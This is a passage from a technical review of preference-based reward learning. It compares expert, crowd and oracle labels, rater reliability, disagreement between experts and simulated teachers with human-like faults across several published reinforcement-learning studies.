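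| Raters | Reliability if r = 0.59 | Reliability if r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

These values are approximate, because 0.59 is a mean of rank correlations and the formula assumes correlations between the scores themselves. r also depends on the runs. Experts agree more easily when some runs are clearly better than others, so r may be lower for two good policies than for a mixture of trainees and unfinished agents. If r were 0.30, a team would need 21 raters to reach a reliability of 0.90.

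Having more instructors grade each run isn't always the best use of their time. The same 66.5 hours could cover 19 runs with seven instructors each or 133 runs with one instructor each. If the team assigned instructors to runs at random and r were 0.59, grading 133 runs would cut the margin of error on a policy's average grade by about half. But with one instructor per run, no one else could correct a good grade given to a dangerous run. Grading many runs once is therefore a good way to compare two rewards, but it helps to have several instructors grade each run when the team is deciding whether particular behaviour is acceptable.

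One expert who labels 900 pairs gives a precise estimate of how well the reward agrees with that expert, but not of how well it agrees with other experts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows how much differences between raters can matter, using human ratings unrelated to control tasks. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters for one measure rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

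### When an average hides a real difference

The Spearman–Brown formula treats disagreement as random error, which averaging reduces. Experts may also disagree because they apply different standards, and in that case a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of how they are divided.

Suppose six of ten clinicians would give a patient with sepsis more fluid and less of a drug that raises blood pressure, and the other four would do the opposite. Averaging their choices gives a moderate dose of both, which none of them would choose. Training on the majority vote would make the reward favour the first approach and count the other as a mistake, even if both are reasonable.

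Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023) note in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that clinicians vary widely in how they treat sepsis. They watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use an automatic system's recommendations on real patient cases. The clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. A label that records only acceptance or rejection would lose this information.

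A team can show some pairs to the same expert twice to tell whether experts disagree because of different standards or random error. If two pilots each repeat their own choices 95% of the time but agree with each other on only 70% of pairs, they probably have different standards. If each pilot contradicts their own choices about as often as they disagree with the other pilot, random error is the more likely explanation. Written reasons also help, since two pilots who both care about smoothness may disagree because they noticed different things.

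Training raters can increase agreement, but may do so by imposing one standard. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), annotators judged whether a planned driving path added a threat compared with an expert's path. The researchers found that annotators needed examples that defined the intended safety preference, and that people outside the research team were less consistent. Examples are useful when there is an agreed rule to teach, but drivers range from cautious to aggressive, and examples chosen by a cautious team would make everyone's labels more cautious.

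Discarding the pairs on which people disagree does not reliably help either. Metcalf and colleagues found that training only on high-agreement pairs did not meaningfully improve their policies. It is safer to keep every expert's original answers, even if a panel later agrees on a verdict, and to report results separately for groups with different standards. Small differences may not need settling. The expert panel in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* counted two insulin adjustments as clinically in agreement if they went in the same direction and the doses differed by no more than 20%.

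### Choosing informative pairs

Experts' time is better used if they judge only pairs whose answers would change the learned reward. For one of their rules for choosing pairs, Merk and colleagues trained a group of reward networks, called an ensemble, on the same labels. Each network predicted the winner of every possible pair, and the annotator judged pairs on which the predictions conflicted.

This rule can miss errors that all the networks share. If none of them has learned that low flying is dangerous, they may all score the same low flight higher, and the rule will give no reason to ask an expert about it. Including some randomly chosen pairs, and some that experts choose for their danger, would reduce this risk.

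Another common rule is to ask the question expected to reveal the most about the reward's parameters. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can waste questions on parameters that hardly affect behaviour. For example, the exact weight for flying in strong wind matters little if the controller will fly only in calm weather. The paper's method takes many rewards that fit the answers so far and chooses the question most likely to leave rewards that lead to similar behaviour where the controller will be used.

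They tested their method on a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, asking questions about one make of arm to learn a reward for another. It did better than the usual rule on all three measures. But a program answered all the questions, and it chose the trajectory with the higher true reward about 95% of the time. Real experts may find the selected questions harder, because two trajectories that plausible reward functions rank differently may also look about equally good to a person.

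Fixing part of the reward in advance also reduces the number of questions an expert must answer. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019), which concerns flight paths for urban aircraft, learned only some of the reward's parameters from an expert's preferences. The method tolerated error rates below 20%. However, the expert's answers cannot correct a parameter that was fixed at the wrong value, and the paper acknowledges that choosing suitable features remains difficult.

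Even if a team chooses all its training pairs this way, it still needs a random sample of pairs for measuring agreement.

### Showing shorter clips

Using two-minute clips would have reduced the time for the 133 gradings in the air traffic test from 66.5 hours to about 4.4, but it would also have hidden much of what the instructors were assessing. An instructor can't tell from a clip taken mid-exercise whether an aircraft will reach its agreed exit height, or whether an early turn was part of a good plan. Repeated mistakes also look like isolated ones when each instructor sees only a fragment.

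The choice of clips can also distort the result. A program that picks the moments when aircraft are closest together will miss faults like Falcon's. Clips from the same run are not independent, so cutting ten runs into 150 clips does not provide 150 separate tests. Short clips are better for judging qualities that show immediately, such as jerky steering, than for judging planning or the delayed effects of a drug.

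### Using decisions that experts already make

Clinicians judge automatic recommendations as part of their normal work. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, a pilot study, recorded whether physicians agreed with each recommended dose. Each patient had at most four clinic visits in the active phase, so the study collected only a few judgements per patient.

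*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such judgements on a much larger scale by treating a clinician's choice to override a recommendation with another treatment as a preference label. A modified dose also shows the direction of the correction. If the system recommends 10 units of insulin and the physician gives 8, the override suggests that 8 is better and that the recommendation was too high.

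They estimate that 50 clinicians managing chronic diseases could produce 500,000 to 750,000 such records in six months, but describe these figures as illustrative. The work comes from a company, Altitude, and they have not yet validated the method. If a clinician makes about 500 recommendations a week, ten extra seconds of data entry for each would add nearly an hour and a half to the clinician's weekly work.

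An override can mean several things. Singh and colleagues distinguish five causes:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not.
- The clinician has the same information but disagrees.
- Time, staffing or equipment makes the recommendation impractical.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

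Only genuine disagreement directly suggests that the reward has misjudged the treatment. The records rarely include the cause, so another program has to infer it.

Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a good heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to start it, while 15 experienced colleagues accept it. A simple count would teach the reward that the drug is a poor choice, an error that Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. They would give more weight to clinicians with greater estimated capability in that area:

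weight = b₀ + b₁ × capability

If capability is 0.2 for the 35 and 0.9 for the 15, with b₀ = 0.1 and b₁ = 0.9, a simplified weighted count gives 9.8 against the drug and 13.7 in favour. With both constants at 0.5, the count is 21 against and 14.3 in favour, so the error remains. This example suggests that protection against suppression bias depends on the weights, although Singh and colleagues say their framework prevents it by construction.

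Clinicians' capability is also hard to estimate fairly. Singh and colleagues' method gives higher capability scores to clinicians whose decisions match the current reward's predictions, so a clinician who correctly disagrees with a faulty reward may lose influence. The researchers propose checking the finished reward against patients' outcomes, but they acknowledge that this needs careful causal analysis, because a patient who did badly after an override might have done badly anyway.

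Overrides can be ambiguous. In the intensive-care simulation, physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. At these rates, if only one recommendation in 20 were unsafe, about 87% of the stopped recommendations would be safe, and a team that read every override as a sign of danger would usually be wrong. Many of the decisions to stop safe recommendations could still be reasonable, since the researchers called a recommendation unsafe only if its dose was extreme.

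Acceptance is also ambiguous. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, which would reinforce whatever the system already recommends. Experienced clinicians may also share a bad habit, and giving them extra weight would amplify it. Once the system stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the records cannot show that it should return. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing such recommendations against held-out cases and clinical guidelines.

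## Do human and synthetic judgements lead to the same result?

Because expert judgement is expensive, most experiments on learned rewards use oracle labels and assume that human labels would have produced much the same policy. A few studies have tested this by training one policy on human labels and another on oracle labels for the same task. The results are often similar, but sometimes the human labels work better and sometimes the oracle labels do. Most of these comparisons used the oracle's reward function to score both policies, and no study recruited its judges for their domain expertise.

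### Early results on robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with labels from a synthetic oracle on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. On each robot task, a person gave 700 labels, while separate runs used 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. In the games, 5,500 human labels often produced results about as good as 3,300 oracle labels did. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling mistakes, differences between contractors and an uneven pace of work may explain the shortfall.

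On Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to run, the policy trained on human labels earned clearly more under the task's own reward function than the policies trained on oracle labels. The contractors who provided the human labels had instructions to put standing upright first and to use speed only to break ties. The reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was apparently a less useful guide. Some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, since an oracle programmed with the same priorities might have done just as well.

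People also had an advantage in the racing game Enduro, where the aim is to pass other cars. An untrained policy rarely passes any, so the score gives it little to learn from. When neither of two clips earns any points, the oracle can only label them as equal. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their labels outscored one trained directly on the game's score. In Qbert, however, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are hard to follow.

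Each human result comes from a single training run, whereas the oracle results are averages of three or five runs. Results also varied more between runs when training used learned rewards than in ordinary training. The large differences are informative, but a small difference on a single task could easily be due to chance.

### Fifty judges for every pair

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple published a more thorough comparison in 2024. A simulated two-legged figure had to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained one policy on human labels, one on oracle labels and one directly on the task's reward function, for 500,000 steps each. The labels came in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000.

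In each round, crowd workers judged 200 pairs of clips. Fifty people judged each pair, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs labelled "cannot tell" and used 100 of the rest, for a total of 1,000 labelled pairs per policy. The workers came from 46 countries and had to be able to read English. The platform kept them anonymous, so the researchers had no information about their backgrounds.

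The main measure was the normalised return. At each point in training, it divides the policy's return by the return of the policy trained directly on the reward function. A value of 1 means the learned reward worked as well as the original function. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Task | Human labels, to step 190,000 | Oracle labels, to step 190,000 | Human labels, afterwards | Oracle labels, afterwards |
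|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on human labels and policies trained on oracle labels performed almost equally well until the last round of labels. After that round, the oracle-label policies did better on all three tasks, by far the most on standing. On that task, the policies trained on human labels barely improved, while those trained on oracle labels did nearly as well as the policy that had the true reward.

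The learned rewards stopped changing after step 190,000, and the policies trained on them for another 310,000 steps, 62% of the total. A flaw in a reward has more effect when a policy keeps training on that reward and no new labels correct it. The later figures therefore partly measure how well each reward held up under long training, and the timing does not show that the last batch of human labels was bad.

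### The first round and the role of ties

The first round gives the cleanest comparison. The policies had not yet received any labels, so the same pairs of clips could be used for all three tasks and both kinds of judge. In later rounds, each policy produced its own clips, so the two kinds of judge no longer saw the same behaviour.

After one round of labels and 20,000 more steps of training, human labels gave higher normalised returns than the oracle's on every task: 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this difference to ties. The figure mostly flails about at this stage, and people called many pairs equal, whereas the oracle never did.

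This might matter under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose two clips have true returns of 12.01 and 12.00. The oracle labels the first as better, and the loss for that label, −log P, keeps falling as the first clip's learned return rises further above the second's. If the pair were labelled a tie, the loss would be −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P), which is lowest when the learned returns are equal. Training on the oracle's label therefore pushes the reward model to separate two clips that hardly differ. With only 100 pairs, the model may do so by using some irrelevant detail.

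This explanation is plausible but untested, because Metcalf and colleagues did not try an oracle that reports a tie when the returns are close. People may also have favoured movements that looked like progress towards standing or walking, much as the contractors favoured signs of progress in Enduro.

Ties also lower the measured agreement between the two judges. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The oracle never labelled a pair a tie, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. If a quarter of the running pairs had been ties, for example, the crowd would have agreed with the oracle on 77% of the remaining pairs (58 of every 75).

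The labels matched least for running, which also had the smallest difference in return, and Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels need not match closely to produce similar policies. The running result supports this only weakly. After so little training, even the policy trained on the true reward had probably not learned to run, so a ratio near 1 may mean that all the policies were about equally bad. Over the first 190,000 steps as a whole, the ratios for running were only 0.40 and 0.42.

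### Keeping only the pairs people agree on

If some human labels are unreliable, discarding the most disputed ones might seem an easy improvement. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first round of labels. They trained rewards on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, on the 100 with the least, and on 100 chosen at random:

| Task | Random | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
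| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Rewards trained on random pairs did better than those trained on high-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within one standard deviation. Rewards trained on the most disputed pairs did worst on all three. High-agreement pairs may have done worse than random ones because people agree most when the difference between two clips is obvious, so a reward trained only on those pairs has few examples of the finer distinctions it will need to make later.

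Only 173 pairs were usable, so the groups with the most and least agreement shared 27 pairs, which would have made them look more alike than they were. The test also covered only one round, when the figure's movements were close to random. Filtering might work differently once the policies are good, but the paper reports no results for that case.

### The oracle grades its own pupils

Metcalf and colleagues used each task's reward function both to produce the oracle's labels and to grade all the policies. If people wanted something slightly different from what the function rewards, a policy that did exactly what they wanted would still get a lower score.

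A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a controller can trade speed against smoothness, but speed² + smoothness² cannot exceed 1. The oracle rewards speed alone, while people value 0.8 × speed + 0.6 × smoothness. Each judge gives perfect labels, and each policy learns perfectly from them. The first policy ends up with a speed of 1 and a smoothness of 0, and the second with 0.8 and 0.6:

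| Policy trained on | Score under the oracle's function | Score by people's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Human labels | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A study that reported only the oracle's scores would conclude that human labels reduce performance by 20%, even though nobody had made a mistake. Metcalf and colleagues reported only oracle scores, as did Christiano and colleagues.

The people and the oracle in the walker study followed different rules. For the walking task, the crowd received the instructions that Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017, which put movement to the right first and used body height to break ties. The oracle added up the values of the task's reward function.

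Those instructions don't require the figure to keep a foot on the ground, and in the example Metcalf and colleagues illustrate, the "walking" figure trained on human labels is running. Policies trained on human labels for this task still averaged 0.80 in the later part of training. The function may therefore be a poor measure of walking as people normally understand it.

This bias makes it more convincing that people's labels produced better policies on Ant and in the first round of the walker study, since they did so even by the oracle's standard. The bias is also unlikely to explain the whole gap in standing, because 0.61 against 0.96 is a large difference and tastes have less room to differ over how a figure stands than over how a pilot flies a loop.

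### Were the judges confused, or did they want something else?

Metcalf and colleagues favour another explanation for the late gap. They argue that the clips in each pair become more alike as policies improve, so people find it harder to say which is better. The oracle can still detect a tiny difference in return.

If this were the main cause, people should have agreed with one another less as training went on, but they agreed more. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to 67%. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern suggests the judging became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip.

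The vote among 50 people would also have removed many individual mistakes. If each person picked the better clip 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority would pick it about 90% of the time. The errors that remain after a vote tend to be ones that many people share.

The evidence differs between tasks. For walking, ties were still common in the last round, and agreement between the crowd and the oracle fell in the last two rounds. Both results would make sense if people could no longer tell good clips apart. For running, ties were also common, but agreement rose slightly.

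For standing, people increasingly had a preference between the two clips, and in the later rounds they agreed strongly with each other on most pairs. Yet their judgements matched the oracle's least on this task overall, and the gap in return was the largest. The mismatch looks more like a shared standard that differed from the function's, or a shared failure to notice something the function measures, than like confusion.

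*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways in which its oracle's labels differ from realistic human labels. The oracle gives exact returns, which people find hard to give, it can label everything, and it makes no mistakes. The walker study removed the first two differences, because both judges compared pairs and each supplied 1,000 labels, and the vote reduced the third. A large gap in standing remained, so the list probably needs a fourth difference, which is that judges can consistently apply different standards.

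The human-trained reward for standing may also have had a flaw that none of the labelled clips exposed, and the policy may have exploited it once the labels stopped. The published averages are not enough to tell whether the gap came from such a flaw or from a difference in standards. Metcalf and colleagues could have tested these explanations by showing people clips from both finished policies without saying which was which. If people preferred the policy trained on human labels, the gap would mostly reflect a difference in standards. If they preferred the other one, the human labels would have produced the worse policy even by people's own standard.

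### Comparisons with very few labels

A more recent comparison used far fewer labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can start from as few as ten labelled pairs. A neural network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar movements get similar numbers. The program then matches thousands of unlabelled clips to the labelled ones using optimal transport, which keeps the total difference between matched items as small as possible. It infers a preference for each new pair from these matches and trains a reward on the original and inferred labels together.

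The policy learns only from recorded runs and never practises in the simulator. This makes it important to know how well it would do with no useful reward at all, since it can get a long way by copying good recordings. The table combines two of the paper's experiments: a test in which every reward was zero, and a comparison of labels from a "scripted teacher" (an ordinary oracle) with labels from people. The hopper and walker figures are scores based on the task's reward function, and the others are success rates in per cent:

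| Recorded data | Every reward zero | Oracle labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half the runs skilled | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, practice runs | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, half the runs skilled | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Robot arm, sliding a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
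| Robot arm, sweeping a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |

The averages were 78.6 with oracle labels and 75.5 with human labels, and the two walker datasets account for the whole difference. Without them, the averages would be 75.2 and 75.6.

On the walker data with many skilled runs, human labels led to a score of 90.8 and oracle labels to 108.1, a larger difference than variation between training runs would normally produce. The score with human labels was even lower than the 100.7 that the algorithm reached with every reward set to zero, although that difference could be chance. When a method starts from ten pairs, one unusual judgement is a tenth of the evidence, and the matching can spread it to many other pairs.

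The scores for the hopper and the walker also include a penalty for using energy, which people cannot see in a video. This may have put human labels at a disadvantage, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people did slightly better than the oracle on the hopper data.

The robot-arm results are a fairer test. Luu and colleagues graded those policies by whether the robot completed the task, which depends less on the details of the oracle's reward function. Results with human and oracle labels always differed by less than two percentage points. Four people, described only as "non-robotic participants", labelled these tasks. The hopper and walker labels came from an earlier project, and Luu and colleagues do not describe the people who gave them.

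The comparison leaves out an eighth dataset, which contains practice runs by the hopper. Oracle labels had not worked for any of the methods there, even in large numbers, so the researchers used human labels for this dataset in their main experiments and scored 91.1. They don't explain why the oracle labels failed. Leaving the dataset out makes human labels look worse on average.

### When people can see the oracle's answer

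Human labels are useful for checking an oracle only if people give them independently of it. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rough hand-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. In one experiment, five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated robot arm that had to open a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward above it, which the researchers call a soft reference.

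That total probably came from the task's own reward function, in which case an unsure volunteer could just choose the higher number. The experiment shows that the method works better than a standard method when people supply few labels through such an interface. But it cannot show whether people and the oracle would have agreed, and the researchers did not report a run with oracle labels on the same task.

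Cao and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong labels on a button-pressing task. When 10% of the labels were wrong, a standard method succeeded only 16% of the time, while a policy trained on the true reward succeeded every time. In the first round of the walker study, the crowd's labels differed from the oracle's on 25% to 42% of pairs and still trained better policies. Because the tasks and methods differ, this only weakly suggests that most of the crowd's differences from the oracle were not random mistakes. Many were ties, which do much less harm than a reversed preference.

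In the study by Bewley and Lecue, labels from survey participants produced poor controllers for a maze and a simulated car, although oracle labels for the same recordings had worked. No simple rule accounts for all these results. People did worse than the oracle on the standing task, even though they agreed with one another, and about as well as the oracle on the robot-arm tasks, even though only four people gave labels.

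### The missing comparison with experts

| Study | Who gave the human labels | Oracle labels for the same task? | How the researchers graded the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors; an author for two robot tasks | Yes | The oracle's reward function |
| Bewley and Lecue | 62 survey participants | Yes | Mainly the task's true reward |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 2,033 anonymous crowd workers | Yes | The oracle's reward function |
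| Cao and colleagues | Five volunteers | Not reported | Success rate |
| Luu and colleagues | Four people for the robot arm; unspecified for the hopper and walker | Yes | Success rate for the arm; a score based on the reward function for the rest |

None of these studies used both domain experts and an oracle to judge the same learned reward on a complex control task. Most of the tasks were ones an ordinary viewer can follow, such as walking or opening a drawer. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if pilots, clinicians or air traffic instructors replaced the crowd workers.

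Experts could bring the human and synthetic results closer together, because they notice things that a crowd worker would miss and so might make fewer labelling mistakes. They could also make the results differ more, because their standards are more demanding and harder to write down, as with the air traffic instructors' standard for safety. Experts are also too scarce to provide 50 votes per pair, so more of each person's errors would end up in the labels.

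An experiment could settle the question for a particular task by training two sets of policies. The algorithm, the number of labels and the starting clips would be the same, but experts would label the pairs for one set and an oracle for the other. The oracle's function would then grade all the policies, and so would other experts, who had labelled none of the clips and did not know which policy was which. The combination of grades would point to an explanation:

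| Oracle's function prefers | Experts prefer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained on oracle labels | Policies trained on expert labels | The experts and the function have different standards |
| Policies trained on oracle labels | Policies trained on oracle labels | The expert labels were too few or too inconsistent |
| Policies trained on expert labels | Policies trained on expert labels | Expert labels were a better guide for learning, as human labels were on Ant |

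The oracle would have been an adequate source of labels for that task if neither judge could tell the two sets apart in a test large enough to detect a difference that matters.

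## How can the gap between an oracle and an expert be narrowed?

Researchers who cannot collect enough expert labels can try to make an oracle judge more like an expert. They can program it to make human errors, change the rule it uses to compare trajectories, simulate several people with different tastes, or replace its formula with a model that reads video or clinicians' notes. One group has instead taught people to judge more like the oracle.

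### Simulated teachers with human faults

An ordinary oracle always answers and never makes a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed a benchmark, or shared set of tests, that adds five faulty teachers to the ordinary one. Each fault imitates something that people do:

| Teacher | Rule for a pair of clips | Setting in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Pick the clip with the higher return | No errors |
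| Stochastic | Pick at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities | Temperature of 1 |
| Myopic | Multiply the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t), then pick the higher total | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Give no label if both returns are below a threshold | Threshold above 0 |
| Equal | Call a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold | Threshold above 0 |
| Mistake | Find the better clip, then reverse the label with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |

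The stochastic teacher, like the noisy oracle in the fast-jet study, gives wrong labels mostly when the two returns are close. The mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time however far apart the returns are, so it occasionally rates a crash above a perfect landing, as a person might by pressing the wrong key.

The myopic teacher works like the short-sighted oracle in the same study and imitates a viewer who mostly remembers how a clip ended. The skip teacher imitates a viewer who declines to choose when neither clip shows anything useful, as is common early in training.

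For the equal teacher, *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy labels, gives the threshold as:

threshold = (clip length / run length) × average return of the current policy × 0.1

Two clips therefore tie if their returns differ by less than a tenth of what an average clip earns. If runs last 1,000 steps and return 400 on average, an average 50-step clip earns 20 and the threshold is 2. If the policy improves and the average return rises to 800, the threshold rises to 4. The formula breaks down in a task such as Chase in the fast-jet study, where returns are never positive. The threshold would be zero or negative, so the teacher would never call a tie.

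Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE makes the robot try out varied movements before the first question, and rescores all past experience whenever the learned reward changes. PEBBLE did better in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues do not link any change in this ranking to a particular teacher.

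The choice of teacher mattered more for how well the methods worked. Both methods often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. The jet controllers of Bewley and colleagues worked despite an error rate of about 20%, so tolerance of errors in one study is weak evidence of tolerance with another method or task.

On hard tasks such as the four-legged walker, teachers that called ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the oracle that always picked the better clip. This supports Metcalf and colleagues' view that ties made their crowd workers' first round of labels more useful. Choosing the pairs the reward model was least certain about also produced more ties on the walker task, yet it trained better policies than choosing pairs at random. Letting an oracle call ties therefore makes it both more realistic and a better teacher.

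All the faulty teachers start from the same reward function, which is also used to grade the policies. The stochastic and mistake teachers make errors independently on each pair, so a vote among 50 copies of the mistake teacher would remove nearly all its errors. Independent errors therefore cannot reproduce the gap that Metcalf and colleagues found on the standing task, which remained after a vote among 50 people and probably comes from something that people share.

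### Judging by the best available choice

One thing people may share is a different rule for comparing clips. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people don't judge a clip only by the sum of its rewards, which the paper calls partial return. They also consider how far the behaviour fell short of the best that was possible. When the result of every action is certain, this shortfall, the regret of the clip, is:

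regret = best possible return from the start − (rewards during the clip + best possible return from the end)

The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts in a safe position and drives at the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In clip B, the car starts out heading for the wall and escapes with a scrape. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

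| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return from the start | 10 | 8 |
| Rewards during the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best possible return from the end | −50 | 10 |
| Regret | 10 − (0 − 50) = 60 | 8 − (−2 + 10) = 0 |

An oracle that adds up rewards picks clip A, because 0 is more than −2. An oracle that compares regret picks clip B, as most people probably would. The driver in clip B did as well as possible from the starting position, whereas the driver in clip A turned a safe position into a near-certain crash.

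The regret rule compares each action with the best available action and ignores luck in the result. It therefore rates buying a lottery ticket as a poor choice even in a clip where the ticket wins. The air traffic instructors judged safety in a similar way when they faulted Falcon's decisions even though its aircraft stayed apart. An oracle that compared regret could detect such faults, provided its simulation included slow pilots and the reward penalised lost separation.

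Knox and colleagues tested the two rules on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants steered a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the reward, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van before comparing clips. The researchers therefore knew the true reward, which is unusual in a study with human judges.

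After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They scored each rule by the average of −log P, the quantity that reward learning minimises, where P is the probability the rule gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward rule scored 0.62 and the regret rule scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57. The regret rule was better, but neither rule came close to explaining how people chose.

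The difference also affected the policies. With about 18 to 91 labels, rewards learned under the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the summed-reward rule. With 181 or more, rewards learned under either rule always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of labels solely to improve the summed-reward rule's results. Without that batch, the rule produced policies worse than random driving.

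The regret rule assumes that a judge can tell good choices from bad ones, and Knox and colleagues expect people with less expertise to be worse at this. Pilots or instructors may therefore follow the rule more closely than the crowd workers did, but the experiment included no experts.

A regret oracle is harder to build than an ordinary one because it needs the best possible return from every state. A program can compute this exactly on a small grid. For flying a jet or treating a patient, a team could estimate it from a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, but the oracle's labels would be wrong wherever that policy is poor. Learning is also difficult because the best possible return changes whenever the learned reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated it with a set of policies prepared in advance.

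If two runs start in the same state, continue until the task is over and involve no chance, the run with the higher return also has the lower regret, so the choice of rule makes no difference. A team can therefore avoid much of the problem by showing experts complete runs with matching starts, although each judgement takes longer.

### Teaching people to judge like the model

A team can also keep the simple rule and ask people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the same delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

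One study compared three ways of influencing people. The first displayed each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen. The second taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for summed reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

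| Method | Rule | People (influenced, control) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Summed reward | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different task | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
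| Training, then a different task | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Summed reward | 9, 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, without a statistical test. In practice, a team also couldn't display the numbers, because it would need the true reward to calculate them.

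Training people to calculate regret did not change their choices in a different task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue, since these participants reported more trouble staying focused than those who had learned to add up rewards. The control group's choices were also fairly close to the regret rule already, which left less room for improvement.

In a further experiment, tunnels moved the van to random places, so luck affected the results. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people consider how a clip turned out, including luck. Instead, it moved their choices significantly towards the regret rule, which ignores luck. A small change in wording can evidently affect labels in ways the designers don't expect.

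The paper concludes that all the training improved the learned rewards, but its results include an exception. People trained to add up rewards followed that rule much more closely, but the rewards learned from their labels were worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since many reward functions can fit the same sums. Labels that match the model's assumptions more closely are therefore not always more useful.

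This kind of training improves measurement if the judge has a fixed reward in mind; otherwise, it can change what is measured. In these experiments, the researchers assigned the rewards and taught them to everyone, so when influenced labels led to better driving, they reflected those rewards more accurately. An air traffic instructor has no such fixed reward in mind. If a team asked instructors which run had "better immediate outcomes", the instructors might rate Falcon's runs as highly as an excellent controller's. Their labels would fit the summed-reward model well but would no longer reflect their standard for safety.

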